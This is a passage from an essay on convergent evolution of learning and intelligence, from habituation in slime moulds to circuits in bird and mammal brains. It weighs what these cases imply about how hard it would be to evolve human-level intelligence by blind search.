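The slime mould *Physarum*, another giant single cell, can get used to a bitter substance. *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes an experiment in which slime moulds had to cross a bridge of jelly containing quinine to reach food. They avoided the quinine at first, but less and less over five days. They still avoided caffeine, and slime moulds that had got used to caffeine still avoided quinine, so fatigue can't explain the change.

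The ancestors of both organisms split from ours well over a billion years ago, long before neurons evolved. Habituation may have evolved several times since then, or all three lineages may have inherited it from a common ancestor. UCSF's *No Brain Required* (2026) reports that *Stentor* learns with molecular machinery like that in human neurons, which could mean that both inherited it. But the mechanisms are not identical. Drugs that block protein production speed up learning in *Stentor*, contrary to their effect in animals, according to *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026).

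Habituation is probably easy to evolve because it needs so little machinery. In principle, a cell could do it with one substance that builds up with each stimulus and blocks the response. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits for it.

Associative learning is more demanding. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. In operant conditioning, it learns the consequences of its own behaviour. Most biologists came to believe that single cells could do neither. Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021), in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, revisited Beatrice Gelber's neglected conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* and argued that the old criticisms of her work should be re-examined.

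Newer experiments have had mixed results. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* reports that amoebae exposed to an electric field together with an attractive peptide changed how they moved, for 44 minutes on average. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* found the same pattern in a study of more than 2,000 cells from three species. Scientific American's *Can a Cell Remember?* describes an experiment on ciliates, the group that includes *Stentor* and *Paramecium*. The cells learned to react to a tone that had been paired with electric shocks, and they remembered it for at least 24 hours. But other conditioning experiments on ciliates, using shock or heat, found no association.

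A shock or an electric field might leave a cell more excitable for a while, which would look like learning. To rule this out, researchers have to give other cells the same stimuli unpaired and show that those cells don't change the same way. The evidence so far suggests an independent origin of associative learning, but it isn't yet strong enough to establish one.

### Learning without a central brain

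The Caribbean box jellyfish, *Tripedalia cystophora*, is the size of a fingernail and has no central brain. It lives among mangrove roots and has to avoid swimming into them. *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (University of Copenhagen, 2023) describes how Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues tested whether it learns to do so from experience. They put jellyfish in a tank with grey stripes on the wall that looked like distant roots. The animals bumped into the wall at first, but within minutes they kept further away and turned in time more often.

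The researchers then removed the rhopalia, the four knobs that carry the animal's eyes, and trained them separately. They showed each one a faint moving bar while giving it a weak electrical pulse that imitated a collision. After five training sessions, the rhopalia responded to the bar with the signals that make a jellyfish swerve. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that the rhopalia became no more responsive than normal when the bar and the pulse came at unrelated times. Claims about learning in single cells need this same control. The experiment also shows that the learning happens in the rhopalia, which have only about a thousand neurons each.

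The result still needs replication, because earlier claims of learning in simple animals have not held up well. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) had concluded that jellyfish and their relatives do not learn associations, because later studies did not reproduce the one positive report, from a sea anemone. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* reports a failed attempt to reproduce some famous flatworm experiments with both the historical methods and newer ones.

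The jellyfish lineage split from ours more than 650 million years ago, but the common ancestor probably already had neurons. Bielecki suggests that learning may be an integral part of nerve cells. If he is right, jellyfish and humans inherited associative learning along with neurons, which weakens jellyfish as evidence that learning evolved more than once. Learning in jellyfish, worms, insects and people would then go back to a single origin, without which we would not exist.

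A common ancestor may have passed on dopamine's role in learning to both roundworms and mammals. The roundworm *C. elegans* can learn which arm of a T-shaped maze contains food. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that worms with a mutation affecting dopamine remember the correct arm much less well. Dopamine is also central to learning from rewards in mammals. Inheritance is the simpler explanation for this similarity, though evolution could have put dopamine to the same use twice.

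### Did neurons evolve once or twice?

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that nervous systems evolved only once, in which case they could have been arbitrarily difficult to evolve. Comb jellies, transparent sea animals that look like jellyfish but belong to a separate group, might prove this assumption wrong. They have neurons, while sponges have none. If sponges were the first to branch off from all other animals, neurons could have evolved once, in the ancestor of the rest. *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* (Jékely, Paps and Nielsen, 2015) explains that if comb jellies branched off first, either nervous systems evolved twice, or sponges and placozoans (tiny flat animals without neurons) lost theirs.

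Studies since 2008 have gone back and forth on whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first. In November 2025, Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King published an analysis in *Science* that put sponges first, but the journal retracted it three months later after they reported errors. According to Science's *Retraction of Research Article* (2026), one problem was that the unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies in the data had biased a score. Settling the order might not settle the origin of neurons, because sponges may have had a nervous system and lost it. The zoologist Max Telford, quoted in Scientific American, finds such a loss entirely plausible, while the neurobiologist Detlev Arendt is undecided.

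The anatomy of comb jellies gives some support to a separate origin. Neurons in their nerve nets fuse into a continuous mesh, which *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes as a convergent solution to coordinating a body. The University of Bergen reports that one of the comb jellies' sense organs resembles an elementary brain and has a pattern of gene activity unlike any other animal's.

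This evidence can make only a modest difference to premise 2′. If neurons were extremely hard to evolve, they almost certainly evolved only once. Suppose that everything biologists know about comb jellies is three times as likely given two origins of neurons as given one. This evidence then favours "easy" over "hard" by at most three to one, compared with 32,000 to one for an undisputed second origin in the earlier example. A second kind of neuron might also not lead to advanced intelligence, since no comb jelly is known to have anything like the abilities of an octopus.

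### Insects, octopuses, crows and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, from which insects also descend, lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* infers that it may already have had a simple central nervous system, because both branches of its descendants have ganglia (clusters of neurons) or brains. Any more elaborate nervous system must have evolved separately on each branch.

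A honey bee has just under a million neurons and can learn to associate sights with food. *Visual learning performance in free-flying honey bees* (2026) found that how well bees learned did not depend on how strongly they responded to sugar or light, so differences in hunger or light sensitivity do not explain why some bees learned better than others.

Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. They use tools, remember what they have learned and communicate visually. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) also reports that they have solved puzzles, unscrewed jar lids, escaped from aquarium tanks and carried shells as shields. An escape is not a controlled experiment, but such a range of behaviour is unlikely to come from fixed reflexes alone.

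The ancestors of birds split from ours about 320 million years ago. In one experiment, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without any training, and used it to pull a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows of her species bend twigs when they make tools, so she may have adapted an existing habit instead of inventing a method. Crows also pass on their patterns of tool use, and members of the crow family deceive rivals to protect hidden food. An African grey parrot named Alex could count and identify objects.

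Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that compares elephants to the non-human great apes for their tool use, number sense, empathy and ability to pass the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise its own reflection. But elephants split from our line only about 100 million years ago, and our common ancestor was a mammal that already had a neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain that people use for language and reasoning. Elephants therefore provide little evidence about how hard it was to evolve a neocortex.

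### Similar circuits in birds and mammals

Birds have no neocortex. Anatomists took this to mean that birds acted mostly on reflex, until Harvey Karten found in the 1960s that the dorsal ventricular ridge of the bird brain contains circuits like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

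Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 combined these approaches. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues followed the growth of a three-station circuit in chicks, mice and geckos. The first station receives information from the senses, the second combines it and the third sends the result to other parts of the brain. The neurons that receive information form first in the chick's ridge, but in mice other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form combine information in mice but do not join the circuit in chicks. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately and became alike.

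However, bird and mammal brains share some components. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles. All three groups share most types of inhibitory neuron, which reduce the activity of other neurons, but the excitatory types have diverged outside the region of the hippocampus. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues) found that birds and mammals also share some of the DNA that controls how the pallium develops.

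Selection therefore seems to have assembled similar circuits twice from a partly shared stock of parts. This is good evidence that such circuits are not a rare accident in animals that already have those parts. The implications for intelligence are less clear, because the studies compared sensory circuits and did not test whether the two kinds of brain learn by the same rule. *Conscious birds* (2025) notes that the cortex-like layers and columns in bird brains occur only in sensory areas. The parts of a crow's brain used for planning and toolmaking may work quite differently from ours.

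### What the lineages still share

All these animals benefited from whatever luck Earth had in its geology or its place in the Solar System. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this kind of luck would be a serious problem for AI designers, who wouldn't need to recreate conditions such as a low rate of asteroid impacts. They worry somewhat more that computer models of neurons, which predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, could still miss some subtle feature that matters.

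Eyes show how easily a lucky inheritance shared by separate lineages can go unnoticed. Eyes are a standard example of convergent evolution, and those of humans, octopuses and flies have very different anatomy. But they all detect light with proteins called opsins and rely on common regulatory genes such as *PAX6*, and the common ancestor already had both. If that ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend, as Shulman suggests, the reason may also be a feature that nobody has noticed.

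Crows and elephants may also have both benefited from a more recent piece of luck, the asteroid that caused the mass extinction 66 million years ago. Older estimates from fossils suggest that brains grew little relative to bodies during the age of the dinosaurs, then grew much larger after the extinction. If large reptiles had been holding back smarter animals, the asteroid helped birds and mammals at the same time, and humans might not have evolved without it. Birds and mammals would then be less independent as examples of evolved intelligence than their 320 million years of separation suggest. Octopuses lived in a different ecosystem, and their soft brains left no comparable fossil record. Still, this kind of luck wouldn't be much of an obstacle on a computer, because a programmer can remove a dominant species from a simulated world at any time.

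Shulman and Bostrom raise a different objection, that the algorithms in octopus or crow brains might not scale to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody can easily extend their methods to other tasks. If the animals' algorithms are similarly limited, their repeated evolution would be weak evidence about how hard it is to reach human-level intelligence.

An animal that helps answer either the scaling objection or the shared-ancestor objection tends to be weaker evidence against the other. Octopuses are the best evidence against a lucky ancestor because their line split from ours so early, but their brains are so unlike ours that they may use algorithms that don't scale. Birds have circuits more like ours, so scaling is less of a worry, but they also share more inherited parts with us. No known animal is both as distantly related to us as an octopus and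 as similar to us as an ape.

### Only one human-level species

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last step is hard. Humans have caused mass extinctions and may have prevented other lineages from taking that step. Other lineages have also had little time to follow us. Suppose that ten lineages were each likely to reach our level about once in 50 million years, so that one of them would succeed every 5 million years on average. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, so the chance that another would have arrived in that time is only about 6 percent, and we would probably find ourselves alone even if the step were easy.

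Shulman lists three ways to interpret the cleverness of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a wormlike ancestor, there may be a hard step between those animals and humans, or the ancestor's brain may have been unusually extensible. Convergent evolution is consistent with all three, but makes it unlikely that getting from primitive nervous systems to animals like crows takes extraordinary luck every time.

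The implications for blind search differ with the ability in question:

- **Simple learning** is probably easy to find. Habituation needs very little machinery and occurs in extremely distant lineages. Even if every animal inherited associative learning from one ancestor, digital organisms in the laboratory evolved it from programs that could not learn, and those programs shared neither our ancestry nor our planet.
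- **Complex animal learning** is probably not very hard to evolve once a suitable nervous system exists. A programmer who started with something like the wormlike ancestor might not need a vast number of reruns to get an animal as clever as a crow, but would still need a rich environment and a lot of computation. Starting without neurons could be far harder.
- **Human-level intelligence** has no independent second case. Convergence rules out some of the ways in which it could have been hard to evolve, so it should make premise 2′ somewhat more likely. It leaves open both a lucky ancestor and a hard last step, and a simulation that had reached the level of crows could still be one improbable change away from success.
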